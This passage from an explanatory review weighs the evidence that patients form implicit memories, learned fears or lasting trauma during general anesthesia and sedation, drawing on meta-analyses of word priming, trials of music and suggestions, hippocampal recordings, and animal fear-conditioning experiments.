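| Deep sedation vs. general anesthesia | 1 of 16 vs. 42 of 103 | 0.10 (0.01–0.76) |
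| Sicker vs. healthier patients | 10 of 17 vs. 23 of 79 | 3.48 (1.18–10.25) |
| Benzodiazepine beforehand vs. none | 7 of 30 vs. 34 of 86 | 0.47 (0.18–1.20) |
| Words played during surgical stimulation vs. not | 38 of 95 vs. 5 of 24 | 2.53 (0.87–7.37) |
| Brain monitor used to guide the dose vs. not | 7 of 25 vs. 36 of 93 | 0.62 (0.23–1.62) |
| Tested after 24 hours vs. sooner | 12 of 32 vs. 31 of 85 | 1.05 (0.45–2.42) |

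The first row seems backwards, since sedation is supposed to be milder than general anesthesia. Part of the explanation is that Linassi and colleagues counted patients as deeply sedated only if they breathed for themselves and did not react to mild prodding or shaking, and some did not react to painful stimulation either. That is deeper than what the American Society of Anesthesiologists calls deep sedation. These patients also received no muscle relaxant, so anyone too lightly sedated could move and be noticed, whereas nearly all the general anesthesia cohorts were paralyzed. Many of the sedated people were also not having surgery. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but with only one positive cohort out of 16, we can't tell which ones do.

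Sicker patients tend to get lighter anesthesia, which Linassi and colleagues think is the main reason these patients have a higher rate. The explanation is sensible, but their own test of depth doesn't support it. They graded each cohort's regimen by its drugs and doses, and 37% of the cohorts on light regimens were positive, against 36% of the rest. These grades are a crude measure of how deeply patients were anesthetized, so the result is only weak evidence against a role for depth.

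The benzodiazepine result is stronger when the sedation cohorts are left out. The odds ratio then falls to 0.35 (range 0.13 to 0.93), which is the figure in the paper's summary. This result is only just significant, and it is one of about 20 comparisons, so a borderline result would be expected by chance.

The last row conflicts with the 36-hour limit, since cohorts tested after more than a day were positive just as often as those tested sooner. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Merikle and Daneman measured the size of effects, and an effect can shrink considerably and still be large enough to report. Linassi and colleagues also included heart surgery and split the experiments at 24 hours, which groups those done at 30 hours with those done at two weeks. The two papers don't settle how long these traces last, and neither has good evidence of word priming that lasts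 for weeks.

### Seven studies out of seventeen

The other review, *Perception of auditory stimuli during general anesthesia* (Fu, Sleurink and colleagues, 2021), had stricter methodological criteria and covered only randomized trials in which the patients, the staff and the people scoring the tests did not know who had heard what. It included 53 trials with 4,200 patients. Seventeen of the trials used priming or similar learning tests, and seven of those (41%) found evidence of implicit memory.

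That is close to Linassi's 36%, but some of the seven positive trials offer very weak evidence. Three come from one Italian team, Aceto and colleagues, who played patients stories such as *Pinocchio* and later asked what certain keywords brought to mind. One of 40 patients gave an answer related to the story in the first trial, three of 54 in the second, and eight of 127 in the third. These results have the same weakness as the *Robinson Crusoe* experiment, because a few people will think of Pinocchio without having heard the story under anesthesia. Without these three trials, four of the remaining 14 are positive.

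In four of the trials Fu and colleagues reviewed, patients did better than chance at picking out the words or sounds they had been played, although they generally felt unsure of their choices and almost none recalled anything. Fu and colleagues classified these results as possible explicit memory because recognition is a direct test. But a patient who picks the right word while thinking she is guessing hasn't consciously recollected it. Counting these trials as implicit would raise the review's total for implicit memory.

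The most recent trial of implicit memory in this review dates from 2015. Interest in the question peaked in the 1990s and early 2000s, so most of the evidence reflects the anesthetic practice of that time, when anesthesiologists used more nitrous oxide than they do now.

### Depth, drugs and surgery

Differences in the depth of anesthesia may explain why some experiments find a trace and others don't, though depth explained little of the variation among the trauma patients whom Lubke and colleagues studied in 1999. Fu and colleagues describe two other trials that compared doses directly. Renna and colleagues gave patients one of three concentrations of the inhaled anesthetic sevoflurane and played eight words once before surgery began. Only the group on the lowest concentration later recognized the words more often than expected. Ghoneim and colleagues compared four regimens in 180 patients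 and found implicit memory only with the combination of an opioid and nitrous oxide. The same regimen also produced explicit memory, which suggests that some of those patients had been awake.

Several experiments with propofol, including Kerssens and colleagues' experiment with fruits and colors, used BIS to keep the anesthesia at a steady depth and found no memory of the words. Bejjani and colleagues played words to 38 heart surgery patients and found no priming the next day, in contrast to Adams's heart patients, who had received isoflurane and an opioid. Lequeux and colleagues compared high and low doses of the opioid remifentanil, in case weaker pain relief would let more words through, and found no priming at either dose. But the patients in the Bejjani and Lequeux experiments had also taken a benzodiazepine beforehand, so either that or the steady depth may have prevented the memories.

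Deeprose, Andrade and colleagues did find priming with propofol, which they reported in 2004. In 2005 they repeated the experiment with 62 patients having minor orthopedic surgery, playing them lists of 28 words. An hour and a half after surgery, the patients completed word stems with the played words more often than expected. Half of them had received the opioid fentanyl, which made no significant difference. The patients also received nitrous oxide, but no benzodiazepine. Fu and colleagues include this experiment among those in which anesthesia appeared adequate by clinical standards, though they accept that patients may have been more lightly anesthetized at times.

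Using a monitor can lead to lighter anesthesia, because its readings may show that a patient needs less of the drug. In a 2009 trial with sevoflurane, Kerssens and colleagues compared patients whose dose was guided by a BIS monitor with patients whose dose was guided by blood pressure and similar signs. The BIS group had higher BIS scores, meaning lighter anesthesia, and only that group recognized words played during anesthesia more often than chance.

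The best hint that benzodiazepines prevent implicit memory comes from three Dutch and British experiments, which all asked patients about facts and made-up names they had been played. In 1992 Jelicic and colleagues tested 43 people after eye-muscle surgery under an opioid and nitrous oxide, and found one of the larger effects in the literature, a correlation of 0.48. Three years later De Roode and colleagues repeated the regimen with 83 patients, but gave midazolam beforehand, and found no evidence of memory. Between those two experiments, Jelicic had also found none in patients who received the inhaled anesthetic enflurane. Fu and colleagues add that none of the trials with evidence of implicit memory had used a benzodiazepine beforehand. Still, these are comparisons between separate experiments. When Westmoreland and colleagues randomly assigned 48 patients to midazolam or a placebo, neither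 group showed any memory, so the trial could not show whether midazolam prevents it.

The made-up names also matter because nobody could have known them before the operation, so a reliable effect on them would mean that the brain had stored something new. But of the four trials with this kind of test, only the 1992 one was positive.

The stress of surgery may also strengthen memory. Fu and colleagues cite Deeprose's 2004 experiment for this idea. In Linassi's review, 40% of cohorts showed signs of memory when the words were played during surgical stimulation, compared with 21% when they were not, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Surgical stimulation can't be essential, though, because the Geneva patients and those in Renna's trial heard nearly all their words before the first cut.

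### Suggestions and music

If the brain can register words under anesthesia, doctors might be able to use this to help patients. Researchers have played anesthetized patients tapes saying that they would feel comfortable and recover quickly. These trials also test for a trace of the words, which would show up in how patients feel and behave rather than in a word test.

Merikle and Daneman pooled 14 studies of whether suggestions played during anesthesia shorten hospital stays, and found an effect of 0.06, which was not significant. An early study had found a much larger effect. In 1988 Evans and Richardson played suggestions to women having hysterectomies, who went home sooner than women who had heard a blank tape, with a correlation of 0.50 among 39 patients. Three years later, Block and colleagues tried suggestions with 209 patients and found a correlation of −0.01. Merikle and Daneman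 also found that patients who had heard suggestions used less morphine, but they advised caution because this result came from only four studies.

In the trials pooled by Fu and colleagues, suggestions played during anesthesia had no significant effect on pain, opioid use or length of stay. Two attempts to change patients' behavior each had an effect in a small trial but not in a larger one. In a trial of 100 smokers, Hughes and colleagues found that more of those who had heard a message about quitting had stopped or cut down a month later. Myles and colleagues tested a similar message in 363 patients and found no difference. Six months after surgery, 8% of the patients had quit, about the rate at which smokers quit anyway. Bennett and colleagues reported in 1985 that patients followed an instruction to make a particular movement during a later interview, but Jansen and colleagues could not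 reproduce the result with more than twice as many patients.

Music seems to help more. Fu and colleagues found that patients who had been played music during surgery reported less pain afterwards and needed somewhat less opioid. Pain was lower by 0.51 standard deviations in the first three hours and by 0.84 at 24 hours, and opioid use was lower by 0.29. A standard deviation measures how much patients ordinarily differ from one another, and by convention an effect of 0.8 is large.

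I would expect an effect of music to fade, so it is odd that the larger figure is the later one.

The 24-hour estimate rests on three trials with 226 patients, too few trials to check whether negative ones had gone unpublished. In one of the music trials, nine of the 15 patients who were played music said afterwards that they had been aware of it, which raises doubts about how deeply anesthetized they were.

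Even if the benefit is real, it might not involve memory. Fu and colleagues suggest that music may dampen the body's stress response during the operation. A patient whose body was under less strain could wake in less pain without storing any memory of the music. Music she can't report would still have had a lasting effect on her, but a word test would not detect it.

### Neurons that respond to words

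Memory tests detect only what remains after the patient wakes. *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (*Nature*, May 2026) reports recordings of neurons in epilepsy patients while the sounds were playing. The surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe to reach the hippocampus, then paused for about half an hour while the researchers inserted a probe with 384 recording channels. The bispectral index (BIS), an EEG-based measure of anesthetic depth, stayed between 45 and 60.

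*Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper, gives the details of the first five patients. The researchers sorted the electrical signals into "units", each either one neuron or a few neurons too close together to separate. Three patients, with 172 units between them, heard short tones, a fifth of which were oddballs at a different pitch. For two of these patients, the researchers swapped the common and rare tones halfway through to separate a response to rarity from a response to a particular pitch.

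About a quarter of the units in those two patients responded differently to oddballs. The researchers then trained a program to detect oddballs from the recordings. It was right 52–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it correctly identified which of the two tones had played 60–76% of the time. Over about ten minutes, the program became better at detecting oddballs and at first became worse at telling the tones apart. Katlowitz and colleagues took this as a sign that the hippocampus was learning which feature of the sounds mattered.

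The recordings from two patients who listened to 10 to 20 minutes of podcasts included 195 units. Most units (165) distinguished between at least two of 12 categories of meaning, and nearly all of them distinguished nouns from other words. From the activity during a single word, the program correctly identified whether the word belonged to a given category of meaning about 60% of the time, and whether it was a given part of speech about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity also carried some information about the words just before and after. Sameer Sheth, one of the senior researchers, said in Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* that the brain seems to anticipate what comes next in a story.

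The published *Peer Review File* shows that *Nature*'s referees were impressed by the recordings but skeptical of some of the claims. One objected that two patients were too few to support the language results, and that the program might be exploiting hidden regularities in speech, such as longer pauses after nouns. The researchers added two more patients, along with ten epilepsy patients who had heard the same podcasts while awake. The awake and anesthetized responses looked much alike. Another referee doubted the evidence of prediction because neighboring words in a story are related, so information about one is partly information about the next. A third found it suspicious that upcoming words seemed easier to decode under anesthesia than in awake people.

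The referees objected most to the word "learning". The oddball effect was tiny, and one referee read it as significant in only one of the two patients. The change over ten minutes might have come from a drift in the depth of anesthesia, from the probe losing some neurons and picking up others, or from neurons responding less to a repeated tone. The researchers replaced "learning" with "plasticity" in the title, but the same referee replied that changing the word did not rule out the other explanations. The referees accepted the paper after further revisions. Its language results are stronger because they come from more patients and include a comparison with awake people.

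None of this establishes a lasting memory, but the patients' failure to recall anything doesn't rule one out. The early version argued that anesthesia leaves the processing of sounds partly intact and blocks consolidation, the step that turns recent activity into lasting memory. That may be right, but the recordings stopped before any consolidation could be measured. The surgeons removed the recorded tissue, but the patients kept the hippocampus on the other side. Playing patients one of two podcasts during anesthesia and later giving them an indirect test on words from both would show whether any trace remained.

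One also cannot tell from the level of activity in the hippocampus whether memories are being stored. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which three anesthetics all reduced firing in part of the hippocampus of mice, but only two of them impaired memory consolidation. The third, isoflurane, did not. In people, the way the hippocampus communicates with other regions may matter more. *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus* (Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 25 volunteers under propofol sedation to study how the drug causes amnesia. According to the review, communication between the hippocampus and the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain, was weaker under a light dose. The change was related to how well the volunteers later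 remembered what they had heard, even though they could still respond at the time.

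## Whether fear can be learned under anesthetics

Learning during surgery can harm a patient if it leaves them panicking at the smell of disinfectant, whereas thinking of "tractor" slightly sooner because someone played the word does no harm. Learning to panic in this way is called aversive conditioning, in which a neutral cue comes with something unpleasant and the person or animal then reacts to the cue alone.

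Fear conditioning matters more for welfare than word priming because the patient feels the fear while awake, even if they felt nothing during the operation. Conditioned fear can also last for years and, unlike word priming, requires the brain to store a new association.

Learned fear does not depend on recollection. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* separates explicit fear memory, which is knowing that something is dangerous, from implicit fear memory, a change in the brain's fear circuits that sets off an automatic reaction. Patients with damage to particular parts of the brain can have one without the other. Researchers can't separate the two in mice, because no test shows what a mouse knows about a danger. This limits the evidence, since nearly all the experiments on fear and anesthetics used animals. They can show that fear persists despite a drug, but not that the animal has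 forgotten where the fear came from.

### The fear circuit and stress hormones

The amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, links the cue to the unpleasant event. Signals about a tone and signals about a shock meet there, and after a few pairings the tone alone can make a rat freeze or a person's heart race. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, exchanges signals with the amygdala and helps regulate how strongly fear is expressed.

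A rat can also learn to fear the place where it received a shock. This requires the hippocampus as well as the amygdala, because the brain has to combine the sights, smells and surfaces that make up a place. A drug that mainly disrupted the hippocampus might therefore prevent fear of the operating room but not fear of a particular beep.

In *Classical Conditioning During Nitrous Oxide Treatment*, Ghoneim and El-Zahaby found that rabbits learned less as the dose of nitrous oxide increased. The drug impaired learning more when a gap separated the cue from the event it predicted than it had in an earlier experiment without the gap. Learning across a gap usually needs the hippocampus, and they concluded that nitrous oxide impairs explicit memory more than implicit memory.

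Stress hormones strengthen this learning. *Epinephrine Released During Traumatic Events May Strengthen Contextual Fear Memory* reports that mice unable to make their own epinephrine (adrenaline) froze more the next day in the place where they had been shocked if they had received an injection of it. The injection raised the concentration in their blood about sixtyfold but did not raise it in the hippocampus, amygdala or frontal lobe, so epinephrine seems to work from outside the brain. The usual explanation is that it excites the vagus nerve, which triggers the release of a related chemical, norepinephrine, in the amygdala. Norepinephrine appears to matter in people too. Sperl, Panitz and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-2 Adrenoreceptor Antagonist Yohimbine Potentiates Consolidation of Conditioned Fear*, found that yohimbine, which increases norepinephrine release, strengthened the storage of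 conditioned fear.

### Fear ten days later

In 1984 Weinberger, Gold and Sternberg reported that epinephrine could enable rats to learn fear under general anesthesia. They paired a noise with a shock ten times in one session while the rats were anesthetized. Ten days later, the rats that had received epinephrine were afraid of the noise. A dose of 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight worked better than 0.1 mg.

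Ten days is far longer than the 36-hour limit that Merikle and Daneman proposed for memory of words. But the learning depended on a hormone injection. The experiment shows that an anesthetized brain can learn fear if it gets enough of the hormone. It doesn't show whether the body releases enough during surgery, when anesthetics and opioids reduce the amount.

El-Zahaby, Ghoneim and two colleagues ran a similar experiment on rabbits in 1994. The rabbits breathed isoflurane at concentrations too low to anesthetize them and learned to close their third eyelid in response to a cue. Isoflurane impaired this learning, and epinephrine did not restore it, even after 360 trials in six sessions. The researchers wrote that they could not replicate the essential aspects of the 1984 result.

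Weinberger and Gold objected in a letter that the rabbit study was an extension of their work and not a replication. They argued that animals learn fear faster than they learn the eyelid response, and that the doses of epinephrine might also explain the difference in results. In his reply, Ghoneim accepted the word "extension" and apologized for underestimating how long conditioned fear lasts, but he still found the conflict startling. The rabbits had received less anesthetic than the rats and 36 times as many trials, and they were tested sooner, all of which should have made memory easier to find. The smaller dose of epinephrine had done better in the rabbits, as it had in the rats, so he doubted that a larger one would have helped.

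Eyelid conditioning relies mainly on the cerebellum, and fear conditioning relies on the amygdala, where stress hormones have much of their effect. Ghoneim's argument fails because it treats learning to fear a noise and learning to close an eyelid as the same kind of learning at different speeds. The rabbit study is therefore weak evidence against the 1984 result. Ghoneim's stronger point was that someone should repeat the experiment with a stable dose of a drug that hospitals use.

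### Newer experiments with dexmedetomidine

Researchers in Taiwan have since come closer to doing that. In *Epinephrine Enhanced Fear Conditioning under Pentobarbital or Dexmedetomidine Anesthesia in Rats*, Chen, Chao and colleagues used several tests of fear. When they trained rats under pentobarbital and injected epinephrine afterwards, this did not change how much the rats froze, but those given 0.1 mg/kg relearned the fear more quickly. Rats jump more at a sudden noise when a cue they fear is present, and epinephrine clearly increased this extra startle in rats trained under pentobarbital.

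Dexmedetomidine, a sedative common in hospitals and animal laboratories, reduces the release of norepinephrine, so one might expect it to be good at preventing fear learning. Rats trained under it with a weak shock remembered poorly, and an injection of epinephrine improved their memory. Rats given a shock twice as strong remembered better, and epinephrine did not improve their memory further, perhaps because a sufficiently unpleasant event can be remembered without it.

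In another of the team's experiments, rats received shocks in an apparatus while sedated with dexmedetomidine. Epinephrine strengthened later avoidance only in rats that had explored the apparatus beforehand while awake. The most likely explanation is that a sedated rat can associate a shock with a place it already knows but cannot learn a new place. Patients may be in a similar position, since they usually see the operating room before they lose consciousness.

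Two master's theses report learning in rats anesthetized with dexmedetomidine. In *Neural mechanism of conditioned taste aversion learning under dexmedetomidine-induced anesthesia in rats* (2023), Cheng gave anesthetized rats lithium, which makes them ill, and found that the larger the dose, the more they avoided the taste paired with it. In *Exploring the Effects of Classical Fear Conditioning Extinction under Anesthesia in Rats* (2025), Chen found that rats could learn to fear a visual cue under the drug without any added hormone. They could also unlearn a fear under the drug when the cue was repeated without the shock, though this took more sessions than usual. Epinephrine sped up the unlearning.

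These results make it hard to dismiss the 1984 finding as a fluke, but they are weaker evidence about surgery. Sedation with dexmedetomidine resembles sleep, and patients under it often wake when spoken to, so some of these rats may have been closer to sedation than to surgical anesthesia.

### Fear of a tone and fear of a place

Dutton and colleagues measured how much isoflurane prevents rats from learning fear. They expressed the dose as a fraction of the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration at which half of animals no longer move in response to a painful stimulus. The rats breathed a steady dose between 0.12 and 0.5 MAC while they received one or three shocks. Some heard a tone before each shock, and others were shocked in a distinctive chamber without a tone. The next day, when the rats were no longer drugged, the experimenters counted how often each one froze when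 it heard the tone or returned to the chamber.

Animals learned less fear at higher doses of isoflurane, but they still learned to fear the tone at doses that abolished fear of the place. This fits the anatomy, since fear of the place additionally requires the hippocampus. Fear was harder to prevent after three shocks than after one. All the doses were at most half of the dose that stops half of animals from moving, so the experiment shows that light anesthesia blocks some fear learning. It doesn't show that any fear learning is possible under surgical anesthesia.

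Very small doses of anesthetic can instead strengthen memory of an unpleasant event, so in this respect they could be worse than no anesthetic. In another rat experiment, 0.08% halothane improved memory of a compartment where the rats had been shocked, and the drug caused clear amnesia only at 0.3%. *Implicit aversive memory under anaesthesia in animal models* (Samuel, Taub and colleagues, 2018), a review, describes such paradoxical effects with other anesthetics too.

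An experiment with sevoflurane suggests that the amnesia depends on the basolateral amygdala. Experimenters trained rats to avoid a dark compartment by shocking them whenever they entered it. The next day, rats trained in ordinary air waited a median of 507 seconds before going back in, while rats trained under a low dose of sevoflurane (0.14 MAC) waited 52 seconds. The same dose caused no amnesia in rats whose basolateral amygdala had been destroyed, which waited 378 seconds.

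This is surprising if the amygdala is where the brain stores fear, and the experimenters took it as evidence that the amygdala adjusts the strength of memories stored elsewhere. They may be right for this task, but the analysis included only 29 of the 54 rats, mostly because many lesions had missed their target. The lesioned rats under sevoflurane also needed about one more shock than the others to learn, which could have strengthened their memory.

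Trauma can also heighten fear without any cue linked to it. Rats that receive 15 shocks in one place later overreact to a single shock somewhere else, much as people with PTSD can overreact to minor threats. In one experiment, rats that breathed 0.2% isoflurane during the 15 shocks still overreacted later, but those that breathed 0.4%, roughly a quarter of MAC, did not. This result is reassuring for patients who get a full dose.

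### Deepening the anesthetic afterwards

An anesthesiologist who realizes that a patient is awake might immediately give more drug. To test whether this could erase the fear, Dutton's team changed the dose right after the rats' last shock. Some rats went back to clean air, some stayed at the same concentration for an hour, and some got a rapid increase to 1.0 MAC for an hour.

After a single shock, the experimenters raised the isoflurane concentration to 1.0 MAC in about 36 seconds, which made no significant difference to the rats' fear. Among rats that had been fully awake for the shock, those given no isoflurane afterwards froze 69% of the time the next day, compared with 67% for those given an hour of deep isoflurane and 59% for those given five hours.

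The closest thing to an exception was fear of a place after one shock at the lowest dose. With eight rats per group, the difference between treatments narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). When the researchers doubled the group size, the p-value rose to 0.09. A small effect could still exist, but a doctor could not rely on it. Isoflurane seems to act on fear learning as it happens or within the first minute or so afterward.

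Ordinary memories may be more vulnerable. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports that propofol anesthesia weakened people's memory of neutral material they had learned shortly before the injection, perhaps up to 30 to 60 minutes. If both results hold for patients, deepening the anesthetic could remove some of the recollection and leave a fear that neither the patient nor their doctor could explain. This is speculative, because it combines results from rats and people, and from isoflurane and propofol.

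### Sedated monkeys and an unpleasant smell

The most detailed evidence comes from *Neurons in the Nonhuman Primate Amygdala and Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2021), in which Samuel, Kahana and colleagues recorded from single neurons in two macaques while the animals learned.

At the start of each session, a monkey heard a new tone ten times. It then received an injection of ketamine (1, 2, 4 or 8 mg/kg), midazolam (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 mg/kg) or salt water. Five minutes later the experimenters began pairing the tone with a one-second puff of propionic acid, which smells foul and stings the nose. They mixed 12 of these pairings with five tones on their own. Forty-five minutes after the injection, once the monkey was alert, it heard the tone ten more times without the smell.

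The experiment measured the monkeys' breathing. A monkey breathes in harder at the tone when it expects the smell, and cuts the breath short when it detects the smell. Even a monkey too sedated to move can show both reactions.

Samuel and colleagues found memory in 26 of the 59 sessions with a drug (44%), including sessions at every dose of both drugs. The neurons seemed to take part:

- Neurons in both the amygdala and the cingulate cortex responded more strongly to the tone during the pairings in sessions that ended in memory.
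- A neuron's response to the tone under the drug predicted its response after recovery, with a correlation of 0.51 in the amygdala and 0.32 in the cingulate. Responses from before the injection were much weaker predictors (0.16 and 0.19).
- Stronger amygdala responses during the pairings went with a stronger breathing reaction later, though the correlation was only 0.22. The cingulate showed no such relation.
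- Neurons in both regions responded to the smell itself about as strongly under the drugs as after salt water.

The researchers concluded that the drugs had left the unpleasantness of the smell intact and that this was enough to drive learning.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that aversive memory may be resilient to anesthetics, but the comparison with salt water is weak support for this. Memory appeared in 44.4% of the salt-water sessions too, but that is only four of nine. With so few sessions, the true rate in undrugged monkeys could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, and the drugs could have prevented a good deal of learning without the study detecting it. Oddly, even fully awake monkeys seemed to learn to expect a disgusting smell less than half the time, which suggests that the test misses some learning.

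It may also count some things that aren't learning. A session qualified as memory if the monkey's breathing at the tone after recovery differed significantly from its breathing before the injection. It also qualified if breathing had changed during the pairings and did not differ significantly from that changed pattern after recovery. With ten noisy breaths to compare, it is easy to find no significant difference. Chance alone would produce perhaps six positive sessions out of 59 under this rule, so most of the 26 need another explanation. The monkeys could have learned to associate the tone with the smell, or a monkey that has just had 12 whiffs of acid could breathe differently at any sound. A second tone that was never paired with the smell would have distinguished these explanations, but the memory test did not include one.

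The rule also partly explains one of the supporting results, that breathing during the pairings correlated strongly with breathing after recovery (0.62) in the 26 sessions with memory but not in the other 33. A session could qualify partly because the two resembled each other. The sample behind the amygdala's correlation with later behavior is smaller than it seems, because the 101 neurons came from at most a few dozen sessions and all the neurons in a session share one breathing score. Even without that problem, the correlation was only modestly significant (p = 0.026).

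The 17 tones came about a minute apart, so the pairings ended roughly 22 minutes after the injection. The memory test began only about 23 minutes after the last pairing, which is too soon to show whether the monkeys would have feared the tone the next day or ten days later.

Many sessions also involved only light sedation. The researchers used a five-point scale on which 3 means a brisk response to a light tap on the forehead or a loud noise, 4 means a sluggish response, and 5 means none. Scores averaged 2.9 at the low doses and 4.4 at the high doses. The scale did not include a test of the monkeys' response to pain, so even a 5 does not establish surgical anesthesia. The accepted manuscript's title included "sedation and anesthesia", but the published title has only "sedation", which is the better description. There were only about seven sessions per dose of each drug, and Samuel and colleagues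 acknowledge that they could not compare the doses statistically.

A sedated monkey's amygdala still responds to unpleasant stimuli, and the monkey probably sometimes learns from them, even under midazolam.

### An odor that became harder to learn

Fear tests measure reactions to the cue, but a memory trace can take other forms. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, exposed rats to a new odor either awake or under propofol anesthesia deep enough for surgery. They then measured Npas4 in a part of the brain that processes smell. Neurons make this protein when experience activates them, and it helps to start the formation of memories. The odor raised Npas4 about as much in the anesthetized rats as in the awake ones. When the rats met the same odor a day later, fully awake, the response was much weaker in both groups, so these neurons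 no longer responded to the odor as new.

The rats' behavior suggested otherwise. Rats prefer to sniff unfamiliar things. When offered the old odor and a new one, rats that had been exposed to the old one while awake spent more time sniffing the new one. Rats that had been exposed to it under propofol sniffed both equally, as if both were new to them.

Jia and colleagues tested the rats again after all of them had smelled both odors while awake. The propofol rats spent more time on the odor they had first smelled under anesthesia, even though they had smelled it twice and the other odor only once. The researchers think that the first exposure had committed certain neurons to the odor without forming a usable memory, and that those neurons could not respond normally when the rats later had a chance to learn it awake.

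Lingering effects of propofol can't easily explain this, because the same rats had no trouble learning the other odor. Jia and colleagues interpret the longer sniffing as a sign that the odor was still unfamiliar, but it could also mean that the rats found the odor more interesting. When the rats had smelled a mixture of two odors under propofol, they later had trouble with one of the components alone but not with the mixture. This suggests that the anesthetized brain had registered the parts without combining them.

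The odors were neutral, so this isn't evidence of fear or distress. It matters because the rats didn't recognize the odor or react to it unusually at first, so both of the obvious tests would have missed the trace. The change appeared only when they tried to learn the odor again. In Chen, Chao and colleagues' experiment with pentobarbital, a trace also appeared only in relearning, but there it made learning faster.

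### Weakening an old fear with propofol

Anesthetics can also affect fears that an animal already has. When something reminds the animal of a fear, the memory becomes unstable for a few hours and has to be stored again, a process called reconsolidation. Interfering during those hours can change the memory.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Propofol Modulates Fear Memory Reconsolidation by Inhibiting D2 Receptor‐Expressing Neurons*, taught mice to fear a tone with five shocks. A day later they played the tone once as a reminder, injected a drug, and tested the mice the following day. Propofol reduced the fear. Midazolam, etomidate (another anesthetic) and dexmedetomidine did not. The timing and dose of propofol were critical:

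| Propofol injection | Effect on later fear |
|---|---|
| 100 mg/kg, 10 minutes after the reminder | Reduced |
| 50 mg/kg, 10 minutes after the reminder | None |
| 100 mg/kg, 6 hours after the reminder | None |
| Without a reminder | None |
| During the period after the original training | None |

The last row agrees with Dutton's result for isoflurane: neither drug erased a fear that the animal had only just learned.

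Li and colleagues traced the effect to a group of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex that send signals to the amygdala. The reminder activated these neurons, and propofol suppressed them. When the researchers artificially kept the neurons active, propofol no longer reduced the fear. They got the same reduction without any anesthetic by stimulating a type of dopamine receptor in that area, so the benefit does not depend on making the mouse unconscious.

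The fear stayed low in later tests designed to bring it back, but that does not prove the memory was gone. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, point out that in some animal experiments with other drugs, a fear that had vanished this way returned when the animal got the drug again before the test. The memory was still there, but the animal expressed it only in the drugged state. If this happened in a patient, they might seem free of a fear until their next operation.

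A reminder can also make a fear worse. In an experiment summarized in NEJM, researchers reminded rats of a fear and then infused a drug that acts like norepinephrine into the amygdala. The fear grew stronger and harder to unlearn. The drug had no such effect without the reminder. Stress while remembering something frightening could therefore deepen the fear, which is a reason to take care with patients who return for surgery after a bad experience.

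A little human evidence supports the propofol effect. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports that patients who recalled an upsetting story just before propofol sedation for an endoscopy later remembered it less well. But this was a test of explicit memory, and a person can forget the details of something and still be afraid of it.

### What is known about people

No experiment has yet shown that a person can learn a new fear under general anesthesia. In 1992, Ghoneim and two colleagues tried to condition changes in sweating, a common measure of fear, in anesthetized people and found no evidence that the conditioning had worked. Samuel and colleagues wrote in their 2018 review that human data are scarce, so they relied on animal studies.

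Experiments with emotional words don't show whether fear can be learned under anesthetics. In *Implicit learning of emotional information under anesthesia*, Gidron, Barak and colleagues played cue words, half emotionally negative and half neutral, to 30 patients during gallbladder surgery and asked for associations two to four hours later. This tests whether the stress of surgery helps negative words leave a memory trace. It can't show that a patient learned to fear anything, because the negative words were already negative before the surgery.

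*Memory formation during anaesthesia* (2015), a review of how the sensory parts of the brain behave under anesthetics, considers memory formation improbable but impossible to rule out. That seems fair for deep anesthesia, and the rat experiments with isoflurane support it. Memory formation is more plausible in a patient who is sedated or lightly anesthetized, in pain, and on a benzodiazepine, since the monkey results suggest that midazolam does not reliably stop the amygdala from responding.

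Researchers could test this during surgery without adding any pain. They could play one tone at each painful step and a different tone at quiet moments, then compare how the patient's skin and heart respond to the two tones a week later.

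## Post-traumatic stress after awareness that is remembered

Nearly all the evidence that anesthesia can cause lasting psychological harm comes from patients who woke during surgery and remember it. They can describe the episode, and researchers can follow them for years. Some were merely interested in what they overheard, while others developed flashbacks, panic attacks or a fear of lying flat.

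### What patients report

The National Audit Project's panel accepted 141 reports as certain, probable or possible awareness during general anesthesia. Pandit and colleagues list the experiences that these patients described most often:

- being unable to move (42%) or to communicate (41%)
- hearing voices or other noises (37%)
- feeling touch without pain (21%)
- feeling the breathing tube go in (21%)
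- pain (18%)
- suffocation, or being unable to breathe (11%)

Most reports described few experiences, with a median of two. Interviews produce higher figures, probably because patients who volunteer a story leave things out. In a 2007 study, Samuelsson and colleagues interviewed 46 patients who had been aware under anesthesia. Of these, 70% had heard something, 72% had felt touch and 43% had felt pain.

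The remarks patients remember are often striking or personal. One mother heard "It's a boy", and another patient heard someone ask how a man could be so fat.

Most episodes seem to last less than five minutes, and the most common are only brief, hazy recollections, according to *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (Odor, 2026). About half of the audit's patients were not distressed. One overheard the surgeons discussing where to make the incision and later repeated the conversation exactly, with more interest than alarm. Another remembered the anesthesiologists struggling to insert the breathing tube, and thanked them for their care.

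A patient who doesn't know that the paralysis is deliberate and temporary may mistake it for a stroke or death. Four of the audit's patients mentioned a fear of dying, and two thought they were already dead. Another patient heard everything, felt no pain, and denied feeling paralyzed when asked directly, but was severely distressed at "being alive only in the head". This patient had a psychotic episode after the operation and developed PTSD.

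### Traumatic memory

People normally remember the gist of an event but forget most of the sensory detail. Someone may remember that a dental appointment last year was painful, but not the sound of the drill. Pandit and colleagues explain that extreme fear can change how the brain stores an event. The resulting memory is rich in sensory detail and hard to control, and recalling it feels like reliving the event.

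They also suggest that a patient's understanding of what is happening affects the kind of memory she forms. A patient who realizes that she has woken during her operation can fit the voices, the touch and the paralysis into one story and later recall it whole, while one who has no idea what is happening may be more frightened and remember only disconnected pieces. This prediction comes from research on memory in general, and the audit did not test it.

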